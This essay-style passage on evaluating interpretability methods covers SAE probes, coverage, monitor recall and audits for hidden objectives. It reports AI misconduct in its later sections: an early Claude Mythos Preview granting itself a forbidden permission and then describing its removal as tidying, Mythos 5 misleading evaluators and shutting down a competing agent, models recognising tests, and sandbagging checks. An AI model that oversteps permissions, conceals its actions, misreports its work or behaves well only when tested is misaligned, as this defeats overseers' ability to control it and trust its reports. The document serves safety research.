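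We can estimate both lengths from the weight decomposition. A component of a 768-by-768 attention matrix takes 1,536 numbers to write down, and one of a 768-by-3,072 MLP matrix takes 3,840. The 205 components for an average token therefore take between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the 28 million in the decomposed matrices. All 10,000 live components take between 15 and 38 million. So the explanation of a single prediction is much shorter than the model, but the full set of components is about as long as the weights it explains.

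Even the short explanation is longer than it appears. Specifying which 205 of the 10,000 components to use takes about 1,400 bits per token. The explanation could instead include the network that estimates importance, and its size would then count too. Written labels would be far shorter than lists of numbers, but coverage would have to be measured on a model reconstructed from the labels.

### Description length

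To compare a short, rough explanation with a long, accurate one, we need to express length and error in the same unit. Description length does this by counting bits. Imagine that someone wants to send a text of $N$ tokens, using a model's predictions to compress it. If they use an explanation in place of the model, the total cost is

$$\text{total}=|E|+N\,\frac{L_M+\Delta L}{\ln 2}$$

where $L_M$ is the loss of the original model and $\Delta L$ the increase in loss from using the explanation. (Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the loss into bits.) With only the important components, $\Delta L$ was 0.23, or a third of a bit per token. Suppose an explanation with this error were 100 million bits shorter than the model. It would give a lower total for texts of up to about 300 million tokens. For longer texts, sending the original model would be cheaper.

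The right trade-off between length and accuracy therefore depends on how much text the explanation has to account for. Over a long enough text, even a small error outweighs any reduction in length. This is sensible for an overseer of a widely used model, because a rare failure matters more when the model handles more requests.

Description length is difficult to use on large models for two reasons. First, the number of bits depends on the language the explanation is written in, and an explanation that is short for a computer may be unreadable for a person. Second, nobody can compute the shortest possible explanation, so a long one may only mean that researchers haven't found a shorter one yet. For the small model above, the components taken individually hardly shorten the full description. Grouping them or finding patterns among them might shorten it more. Bushnaq and colleagues developed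 a way to group components by description length, but they rarely used it because most components were interpretable on their own.

### Compact proofs

We can score an explanation by what it lets us prove, rather than by its error on a sample of text. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a one-layer transformer without MLPs that takes $K$ numbers and returns the largest.

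The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers and $K=4$, that is $64^4$, or nearly 17 million inputs. If we know that the model works by using an attention head to give the most weight to the largest number and copy it to the output, we can check these two steps separately. We compare the attention each number receives with that of every other number, which takes about $64^2$, or 4,096, comparisons, and then check that each of the 64 numbers is copied correctly.

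In general, a program called a verifier takes the model's weights θ and the explanation $E$, and returns a number that is guaranteed not to exceed the true accuracy:

$$V(\theta,E)\le\text{accuracy}(\theta)$$

The verifier checks everything against the weights, so a wrong explanation can lead to a weak guarantee but not a false one. If the model is 99% accurate and the verifier can guarantee only 40%, either the explanation has missed something important or the proof doesn't make full use of it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that any explanation of a model's mechanism can be graded this way, however it was found. Precise and correct explanations give higher guaranteed accuracy, and simple ones require less computation. Running the model on every input is the equivalent of copying it, since this gives a perfect guarantee but takes the most computation.

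Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the model allowed shorter proofs, and that explanations closer to the model's real mechanism gave stronger guarantees. They describe the evidence as preliminary. They couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and none of the proofs taught them anything new about how the model works.

The main obstacle to extending short proofs to larger models is a problem called compounding structureless errors. A trained weight matrix contains the pattern that the explanation describes, plus many small leftovers without any pattern. A short proof can't list the leftovers, so it has to allow for the largest error they could cause together. It has to do this again at each matrix, and the overestimates multiply. If each step doubles the overestimate, the estimated error is about a thousand times too large after ten steps, and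 the guarantee is worthless. Checking every input instead is impossible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and texts of 512 tokens allow more than $10^{2{,}400}$ inputs.

### Surprise accounting

Gross and colleagues suggest that it may help to give up worst-case guarantees and estimate what typically happens instead. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Jacob Hilton works, has proposed a way to score explanations of this kind, which it calls surprise accounting. Before we have an explanation, a model's behaviour looks like an enormous coincidence. A good explanation makes the behaviour expected, without relying on too many coincidences of its own. Surprise is measured in bits, with $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for something that had probability $p$:

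$$\text{total surprise}=\log_2\frac{1}{P(E)}+\log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid E)}$$

The first term measures how surprising the facts asserted by the explanation are, and the second measures the surprise that remains once we accept those facts.

For example, suppose a small logic circuit has ten inputs, each true or false, and returns "true" for all 1,024 combinations. If we treat every output as a coin toss, this is a coincidence of 1,024 bits. Checking all the combinations proves that the pattern holds, but the total stays at 1,024 bits because each result is still a separate fact. Then we notice that the last step of the circuit returns "true" if at least one of two wires is true, and that both wires come from the same input, with exactly one of them reversed. One of the two must therefore always be true. If the wiring were random, both wires would come from the same input with a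 chance of 1 in 10, and exactly one would be reversed with a chance of 1 in 2, so this wiring is a coincidence of $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits. Because it explains every output, the total falls from 1,024 bits to 4.3.

This way of counting also handles explanations that merely copy the model. Stating the value of every weight always leaves no surprise in the behaviour, but for the 67-million-parameter model, at 16 bits per weight, it takes about 1.1 billion bits. An explanation improves on such a copy only if its total is lower.

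Probabilities are harder to assign in a trained network than in the logic circuit, where it was easy to say what random wiring would look like. One has to decide what to expect of a weight matrix before knowing anything about it, and which quantities to treat as independent until someone finds a connection between them. Different choices give different totals, and there is no generally accepted method for making them in a large network. A worst-case proof avoids these choices, but it has to assume the worst about every small part left unexplained. An estimate that treats those parts as random noise will usually be much closer to the truth, but it will be wrong exactly when they have a pattern that nobody has noticed.

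## Why the two measures disagree on the same model

A probe score and a coverage figure for the same model can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A model uses ten subsystems equally often, and an evaluator has 1,000 test inputs for each. A probe for a property that half of the inputs have is right 96% of the time on two subsystems and 62% of the time on the other eight. The evaluator also has a library of 50 explanations. With only the explained parts running, the model gives its original output on 800 of the 2,000 inputs for the first two subsystems and on 100 of the 8,000 inputs for the other eight.

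| Test inputs | Probe accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Two subsystems | 96% | 40% |
| Other eight subsystems | 62% | 1.25% |
| All ten | 68.8% | 9% |
| All ten, corrected for a baseline | 37.6% | 5.2% |

The last row takes away what a method without any skill would achieve, and rescales the rest so that a perfect score is still 100%. With $s$ for the score and $b$ for the baseline,

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

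For the probe, $b$ is 50%, the score expected from coin tosses. For the library, suppose that a trivial rule, such as always predicting the most common next token, reproduces the model's output on 4% of inputs. The corrected coverage is then 0.05/0.96, or 5.2%. If the rule does equally well everywhere, it beats the library on the eight subsystems.

Researchers introducing the probe would probably report 96%, because they would test it where they had developed it. An evaluator who held out the other eight subsystems would report 68.8%, preferably alongside the 62%. A study of circuits in the two subsystems would report 40%. An assessment of the whole library would report 9%, or 5.2% if corrected for the baseline.

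The probe's 96% and the library's 9% differ in both the inputs tested and the question asked. Extending the probe's test to all ten subsystems lowers its score by 27 points, and then replacing the probe with the library lowers the score by another 60. In the opposite order, replacing the probe lowers the score by 56 points and extending the test lowers it by 31. Either way, about two-thirds of the gap comes from replacing the probe, which changes the question.

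### A yes-or-no answer and a whole output

The probe only has to give a yes-or-no answer, while the library has to reproduce an entire output. We can compare the two tasks in bits. If the probe errs equally often in both directions, an answer with accuracy $p$ is worth

$$I(p)=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 0.76 at an accuracy of 96% and only 0.04 at 62%. A perfect probe would supply one bit. By comparison, the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed predicts the next token 11.7 bits better than uniform guessing does. A library that captured the probed property perfectly and nothing else would leave most of that model's behaviour unexplained.

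The model might not use the property, as Elazar and colleagues found in one of their tests of BERT. A library could then omit the property without losing any coverage, even if a probe detects it accurately.

An experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) changed one measure while barely affecting the other. Chanin shuffled the decoder, which holds each feature's direction, in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B. The features were still active on the same inputs, but each one now contributed another feature's direction, so the SAE could no longer rebuild the activations. A probe on the five most relevant features was almost as accurate as before (85.7% against 85.8%), and the automated label score stayed at 0.79.

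A test that uses the decoder did detect the damage. It edits features to change one fact the model uses about a city, such as its country, and checks whether other facts, such as its language, stay the same. The score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, the same score as an SAE with random weights.

Detecting a concept is also different from controlling it. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out that the features that predict a behaviour are not always the ones that change it. They strengthened chosen concepts inside four language models and checked whether the generated text then mentioned them. The results varied between concepts and models, and the edits often produced less coherent text than a simple prompt for the same concept.

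### Where researchers choose to test

In the example, testing the probe only on the two best subsystems raises its measured accuracy from 68.8% to 96%. Researchers can do this without intending to mislead anyone, because they test where they have labels, and they mostly have labels for properties that people already understand.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, lists as a limitation that its tests with labelled concepts examine only a fraction of each SAE's features. A later addition to the benchmark has 113 probing tasks. Even if each task used five features that no other task used, together they would examine 565 features, less than 1% of an SAE with 65,000.

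Selection can also inflate coverage. The library in the example covers 40% of the inputs for the two subsystems its makers studied most, and a reader could mistake this for a figure about the whole model.

### Common and easy inputs

The ten subsystems in the example are equally busy. If 90% of real traffic went to the two well-studied ones, coverage would be

$$0.9\times 40\%+0.1\times 1.25\%\approx 36\%$$

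instead of 9%, and the probe's accuracy would be 92.6%. Neither the model nor the library would have changed. The 36% would be a fair description of ordinary use, but it would hide the fact that the library explains almost nothing in eight of the ten subsystems.

Averages over features can also err in the opposite direction, by giving rare features too much weight. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in their 2025 report on negative results for SAEs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15,000 of an SAE's 16,000 features each respond to one particular pair of words and have perfect labels, while the other 1,000 are unreadable but account for nearly all of the reconstruction. About 94% of the features are then readable. But if one readable and 99 unreadable features are active on a typical token, only 1% of the active features are readable. The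 DeepMind researchers recommend also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it is active.

Easy test tasks hide differences between methods because almost every method does well on them. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations he built from 16,384 known features. For almost every SAE, probes on 16 SAE features could tell whether a known feature was present with over 99% accuracy, if the SAE had room to learn that feature. Yet when Chanin matched the SAEs' directions with the true ones, the average similarity was only between 0.56 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match.

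### Information that the library leaves out

An ordinary linear probe with weights $w$ reads both the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ and the error $e$ that it leaves:

$$w^\top h=w^\top\hat h+w^\top e$$

The SAE's features account only for the term with $\hat h$. If the property lies mostly in $e$, an ordinary probe can detect it even though no feature in the library reflects it. This can happen even when $e$ accounts for little of the variance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give this as one reason detectors built from SAE features start at a disadvantage.

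On the two well-studied subsystems in the example, the library fails on 1,200 inputs and the probe errs on 80, so the probe is right on at least 1,120 inputs that the library can't reproduce. This doesn't prove that the property lies in the missing part, since the library may fail on those inputs for other reasons. A direct test is to train another probe on the reconstructions and see how much worse it does.

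At DeepMind, Smith and colleagues ran this test for harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) to some harmful requests and turned others into innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a harmful text. They then tested the probes on new data, with different collections of requests, jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

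A linear probe on the original activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the new data. The harmful-request classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested did far worse on new datasets, but their training data had no deliberately difficult cases.

A probe on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUROC 0.0018 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on the new data. Out of 1,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, this probe ranks about two more pairs wrongly on familiar data and about 48 more on the new data. The SAE had thus discarded information that mattered much more on the new data than on familiar data, where it hardly mattered. Training the SAE further on chat data only reduced the AUROC drop on the new data to 0.039.

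The DeepMind researchers also built probes directly from SAE features. No single feature was enough even to fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on new ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

They suggest several explanations and suspect more than one applies. The SAE may have missed some relevant concepts or learned them imprecisely, in which case better SAEs would help. Accidental patterns in the data may have their own features, and nothing in a probe's training would favor the meaningful features over these. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not reduce it to a short list of features.

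### SAE-based probes on 113 datasets

Harmful intent could be an unusually bad case for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets, with tasks from recognising the names of basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each SAE-based probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The ordinary probes were five types of classifier trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

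The researchers asked whether someone who already has ordinary probes would gain anything by adding SAE-based ones. For each dataset, they selected the probe with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE-based probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE-based probe for 14 datasets, but the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE-based probes. The researchers acknowledge that having more candidates makes it more likely that one scores best on validation by luck. But SAE-based probes also did worse on average in direct comparisons. They brought no consistent benefit when the researchers reduced the training data, made one class much rarer or corrupted some of the labels.

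The researchers tested eight of the tasks on altered inputs, where SAE-based probes often lost more accuracy than ordinary probes. One feature, automatically labeled as mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all, a failure that testing the label on English text would not have revealed.

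How often SAE-based probes win depends on which probes they are compared with. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for them on a single dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on many datasets and found that it beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of the datasets. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE-based probes won on 2.2%. When the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens, the SAE-based probes' win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7%. A team that used one favourable dataset and a weak baseline could have concluded that SAEs improve probes.

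These results don't show that the features are meaningless. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true concepts, if anyone could list them, might give a probe only a small advantage over one trained on raw activations.

### Better reconstruction without better features

Developers of new SAE designs usually try to improve reconstruction for a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this also makes the features more useful. They scored over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two models and found that better reconstruction did not reliably come with better results on practical tasks.

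The clearest case was the Matryoshka SAE, which has nested dictionaries. It is trained to reconstruct the activations from a small group of features alone, from a larger group that contains the small one, and so on up to the full dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, with a typical number of active features, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures, although they reconstructed activations somewhat less well than some other designs.

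Feature absorption helps explain how better reconstruction can produce worse features. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE could activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature on the same token. But training penalises active features, and the SAE can use one fewer if the "pig" feature also contributes the direction for "mammal". The "mammal" feature then stays inactive on pigs. Reconstruction stays just as accurate, but anyone who uses the "mammal" feature as a detector will miss pigs without knowing why. Similarly, a feature for words starting with S might activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

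The conflict grew worse when Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 features. Reconstruction and label scores generally improved, but absorption increased in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage in one of the main tests. The researchers think this model may represent the tested concepts too weakly for the test to work. They decline to combine the eight measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide such conflicts.

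### How much of the disagreement is noise

Two measures can also disagree because at least one of them is unreliable. Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, audited six of its measures in 2026. He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation between the runs had to come from the measure.

From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference is significant at the usual 95% level:

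$$|\Delta|\ge t_{0.025,4}\,s\sqrt2\approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $t_{0.025,4}$, about 2.78, allows for the uncertainty of estimating $s$ from only five runs.

| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation as share of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated label score | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
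| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last two measures test whether a concept occupies a few features of its own. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on data in which, for example, profession and gender always coincide. They switch off the features most associated with gender and check whether the classifier now relies on profession. For targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the features most important for one profession and check whether only the probe for that profession gets worse. With 50 features, the smallest reliable difference on this measure is almost as large as the average score.

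Scores on both measures also got worse as training went on. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them during training. When the tests switched off 500 features, the scores of all four declined. With the standard setting of ten features, the spurious correlation removal score still declined for two of them.

The measures might be right. SAE training rewards reconstruction, and if this leads to more absorption, longer training could make concepts harder to separate. For spurious correlation removal, the tests on artificial activations with known features are evidence against this. With ten features, an SAE that contained exactly the right features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500, SAEs closer to the known features tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64). The evidence on targeted probe perturbation is less clear, because its correlation with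 closeness to the known features was about zero with ten features but 0.60 with 500, the setting in which its scores declined during training.

Chanin recommends against using either measure. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five measures, including these two, so the evidence for that design now comes mainly from the other three: absorption, probing and the test that edits facts about cities.

Finally, Chanin checked whether different measures rank the same SAEs in the same order. For four SAEs he had deliberately made very different, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44. For four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single training setting, it was 0.08, or almost no agreement. Two versions of the same probing test, one using one feature and the other using ten, had a correlation of −0.4. The averages are rough because each comparison involved only four SAEs, and a rank correlation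 over four items can change only in steps of 0.2. They also come from only one language model.

Noise of this size is too small to explain a gap like the one between 96% and 9%, but it can explain why a probing measure favours one of two very similar SAEs and a disentanglement measure favours the other. Repeating both measurements with several seeds is a sensible step before looking for a deeper reason. Reconstruction error separated the SAEs more consistently than any other measure in the audit, but Karvonen and colleagues' results show that this consistency doesn't make it a good guide to useful features.

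### Looking for concepts nobody specified

Results like these led the DeepMind team to give SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues think the negative results apply more narrowly, to tasks where someone has named a concept in advance and wants to detect, strengthen or remove it. Probes and prompts are well suited to those tasks. SAEs have done better when researchers were looking for concepts they didn't already know, such as what makes people click on a headline.

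To find such concepts, researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the features that best predict the number of clicks, and have a language model label them. Each label is a hypothesis, for example that headlines about surprise get more clicks. In earlier work by Movva and others, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. In another study, researchers applied the same idea to data on which AI answers people prefer and found that people often preferred toxic answers, which would be a problem for anyone training a model on that data.

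Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. The test is unaffected if the feature was inactive on some relevant headlines, whereas a detector built from the same feature would miss them.

The DeepMind and 113-dataset studies partly support this defence. While preparing their data on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing this and other formatting differences probably helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used a feature to discover that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled,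 but they could find the same errors with an ordinary probe by looking at the sentences where its output differed from the labels.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider work on known concepts, such as steering a model, more important. Also, a direct test will expose a wrong hypothesis, but it can't supply one that the SAE missed. Chanin cites earlier research in which only about 30% of features reappeared after retraining with a different seed, so a single SAE may miss many concepts.

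## What each measure allows an overseer to conclude

An overseer deciding whether to approve a model may want to make three kinds of claim about it. A presence claim is that the model has a known problem, such as covering up breaches of its instructions. A detection claim is that the developer's monitors would catch this problem if it occurred. An absence claim is that the model has no serious problems, including kinds nobody has thought of.

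One well-confirmed case is enough to support a claim that a problem is present. A probe's alarm or an active feature can lead investigators to such a case, which they can then check by reading the transcript or changing the activations. A library of features that explains very little of the model can still help if the problem lies in the part it explains.

A claim that a monitor can detect something depends on the monitor's recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, measured on data like those it will be used on. Coverage is almost irrelevant to this claim, because detection doesn't require an explanation of how the model works.

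Probes alone can't support a claim that a model has no problems, because nobody can label examples of a problem that nobody has described. Coverage is more relevant because it measures how much of the model's behaviour an auditor could have inspected. But the auditor still has to recognise the problem, and a harmful plan may consist of parts that each look harmless.

| Claim | What a probe score adds | What coverage adds |
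|---|---|---|
| This known problem is present | A reason to investigate, if false alarms are rare | Little, if the problem lies in the explained part |
| We would catch this known problem | Direct evidence, if the test data resemble actual use | Almost nothing |
| No serious problem is present | Evidence about the tested kinds of problem only | Evidence, if the inputs would reveal the problem |

### A monitor that meets untested misconduct

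Suppose a monitor catches 95% of cases of the kinds of misconduct its makers tested, and 10% of all other cases. (These numbers are invented.) If the tested kinds make up a share $q$ of the misconduct that actually occurs, overall recall is

$$R=0.95\,q+0.10\,(1-q)$$

Recall is 78% if the tested kinds make up 80% of cases, and 27% if they make up 20%. A developer who knows nothing about $q$, the tested kinds' share of cases, can only say that recall is between 10% and 95%. To promise 90% recall, the developer would have to know that the tested kinds make up at least 94% of cases.

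Estimating $q$ from the monitor's alarms is misleading. If 20 of 100 cases of misconduct are of the tested kinds, and the monitor catches 19 of those and 8 of the other 80, then about 70% of the cases it catches are of the tested kinds. A developer who used that 70% as $q$ would estimate overall recall at 70%, when it is actually 27%.

Recall can also fall because the model has improved. Suppose 80 of 100 cases are of the tested kinds, and the developer retrains the model so that 90% of those 80 no longer happen. That leaves 8 cases of the tested kinds and 20 others. Recall drops from 78% to 34%, but the number of missed cases also falls, from 22 to about 18. A developer who reports recall should therefore also estimate the number of missed cases.

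The 10% detection rate for untested kinds of misconduct could mean two things. If the monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each incident, a model that repeats the same misconduct 20 times has an 88% chance of setting off at least one alarm. If the monitor instead detects one untested kind in ten and always misses the rest, repetition doesn't raise the chance above 10%. Cooney and colleagues tested probes on hidden assumptions about gender, and the older probe did no better than chance on that whole type of lie, which suggests that the second, more pessimistic reading is often closer.

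### What a clean audit shows

An auditor who looks for a hidden objective and finds none has learned something, but how much depends on the chance that the audit would have exposed one. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit and $c$ the chance of exposure if there is one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after a clean result:

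$$P(\text{hidden objective}\mid\text{clean audit})=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)}$$

The table starts from a probability of 10%.

| Evidence | Chance of exposure | Probability after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Library with low coverage | 9% | 9.2% |
| Targeted probe with proven recall | 80% | 2.2% |
| Library with high coverage | 90% | 1.1% |
| Nearly perfect audit | 99% | 0.1% |

The library in the ten-subsystem example covers 9% of inputs. If it also has a 9% chance of exposing a hidden objective, a clean result is almost no evidence that the model lacks one. A clean result from the probe is much stronger evidence, even though the probe explains nothing about the model, provided its 80% recall applies to the objective in question.

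That condition is hard to meet. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the hidden objective resembles those the developers validated the probe on, and that the probe's recall is 80% for such objectives and 10% for others. The probe then has a 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%, chance of detecting the hidden objective, and a clean result leaves a 7.1% probability that one exists, instead of 2.2%.

Using coverage as the chance of exposure is also a rough assumption. An objective that affects one input in 10,000 could lie entirely outside a library with 99.99% coverage. Auditors also have to find the relevant entry and understand it. If they have a 50% chance of doing so, a library with 90% coverage exposes the objective 45% of the time, and a clean audit leaves a 5.8% chance that the objective is present. Coverage can also understate the chance of exposure, because a small library may happen to contain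 the feature that reveals the objective.

False alarms matter most when the audit finds something. If the targeted probe also raises an alarm on 20% of models without a hidden objective, an alarm raises the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to only 31%. The investigators would then need other evidence before claiming that one is present. A clean result from the same probe leaves a probability of 2.7%, only slightly higher than it would be without false alarms.

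### Audits of models with planted objectives

To measure the chance that a hidden objective will be exposed, researchers need models whose hidden objectives they already know. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have one, and other researchers tried to find it without being told what it was. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a test of real understanding, because the investigators have to discover the objective, not just detect one that has been named for them.

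Repeating such a game many times gives an estimate of $c$. The estimate applies to objectives researchers know how to plant. A real objective might be better hidden or not resemble a single objective.

Anthropic has used an audit of this kind to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. As The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains, an NLA has two modules. A verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a text, and a reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into a vector:

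$$\hat h=R(V(h))$$

Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts both modules to bring $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$. An NLA must encode the activation as text, whereas an SAE encodes it as a short list of active features.

Researchers can score the reconstruction by the share of variance it explains, as they do for an SAE. A high score would show that the text carries much of the information in the activation. It wouldn't show that the text is true, because the two modules train together. The verbaliser could add false details that don't affect the reconstruction, or use odd phrases as a code that only the reconstructor can decode.

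NLA explanations often contain false details. According to The Decoder, they get the general topic right about 64% of the time but specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time, so an auditor who notes ten such details can expect two or three to be correct. The method also takes a lot of computation and reads only one layer at a time.

In the audit benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw, a tendency to please the reward model, which scores answers during training. Agents with an NLA identified this flaw in 12% of runs without seeing the training data. Agents that could only talk to the model, or that used SAE tools, almost never did.

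The NLA therefore clearly improved on the alternatives, but a 12% chance of exposing a hidden objective is low. If that chance applied to every hidden objective, one run that found nothing would lower a 10% prior probability of a hidden objective to 8.9%. Ten such runs would lower it to 3.0% if they were independent. They probably aren't, since all ten would use the same tool on the same model, and every run would miss an objective that the tool can't put into words.

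### Internal evidence about Claude models

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Opus 4.6 refused and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test. The NLA's explanations did mention this, with phrases such as "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the NLA's explanations showed signs in more than 5% of cases that the model recognised a test, but the model hardly ever wrote this down.

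NLAs often invent details, so a single explanation of this kind is weak evidence. The rates are more informative, particularly if they are much lower on ordinary conversations, where nobody is testing the model.

Another finding from Opus 4.6 has better support. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, and the researchers guessed that the training data contained English prompts with answers in other languages, which they later confirmed. That claim rests on the data, so it would hold even if every NLA explanation were unreliable. Peng and colleagues recommend using SAE features in the same way, as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test.

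Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, contains similar cases. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts how an early version inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the code and described the removal as tidying. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and a verbaliser labelled the step "cleanup to avoid detection".

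The record of the model's actions was enough to show that it had broken a rule. The internal evidence bears on whether it meant to hide this, which is harder to tell from the outside. Two internal methods supported the same conclusion, but both used the same model's activations and could share errors.

In another case, Mythos Preview lacked a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active. That label is only limited evidence of what the feature represents. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) points out that a feature researchers took to mean "God" could activate on any vaguely religious text and even on unrelated text.

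Anthropic is "fairly confident" that these were attempts to complete the user's task by unwanted means and not steps towards an unrelated hidden goal. The cases show that internal tools can reveal concealment when researchers look where it happens, but they can't establish that there was no such goal.

### Checking other evidence from the inside

Internal measurements can also show an overseer how far to trust behavioural tests. According to Transformer, Anthropic's tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing anything about it. Astral Codex Ten reported lower probe results for Mythos, at 8% to 17%, so the rate probably depends heavily on the tool and the tests. At either rate, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

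Anthropic's researchers tried to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in their existing tests. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to build a steering vector, a direction associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the model showed misaligned behaviour roughly 8% of the time, as Nanda and colleagues recount.

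The subtraction may have revealed how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, or it may have disturbed the model in some other way. Nanda and colleagues say that telling these apart is a core difficulty of such work. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help with this, as it does when researchers test a probe's direction. Even with this unresolved, the result is a good reason to question the original 0%.

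Some checks still rely on what a model writes down. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of one such check, in which a language model searched for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thinks a model that was holding back might not always mention it, but would probably mention it sometimes.

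Finding no admissions of sandbagging in a sample of 1,000 transcripts is more reassuring if sandbagging usually comes with an admission. If a model sandbagged in 5% of transcripts and 2% of those contained an admission, one transcript in 1,000 would contain one on average. Even a grader that never missed an admission would then have a 37% chance of finding none in the sample. A probe or an NLA could help because it doesn't depend on an admission in the transcript, but its recall on unspoken sandbagging is hard to establish for the same reasons that deception is hard to label.

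### How a developer argues that no serious problem is present

Developers don't rely on interpretability alone to claim that a problem is absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments about known and unknown problems in Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. It claims that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely to exist. For known misalignment, and for severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low.

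Anthropic bases its claim about pervasive misalignment on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes it designed to produce bad models, how it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds, and "very unlikely" overall.

Whether moderate supports add up to a strong one depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and each support halves the odds. Four independent supports would reduce the probability to about 1.5%. But if all four would look the same for a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, they count for little more than one against that kind of model, and the probability would be about 11%. Anthropic lists as limitations of the report that models may recognise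 tests more often than it believes and that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, the report also raised Anthropic's overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about its work and shut down a competing agent in controlled experiments.

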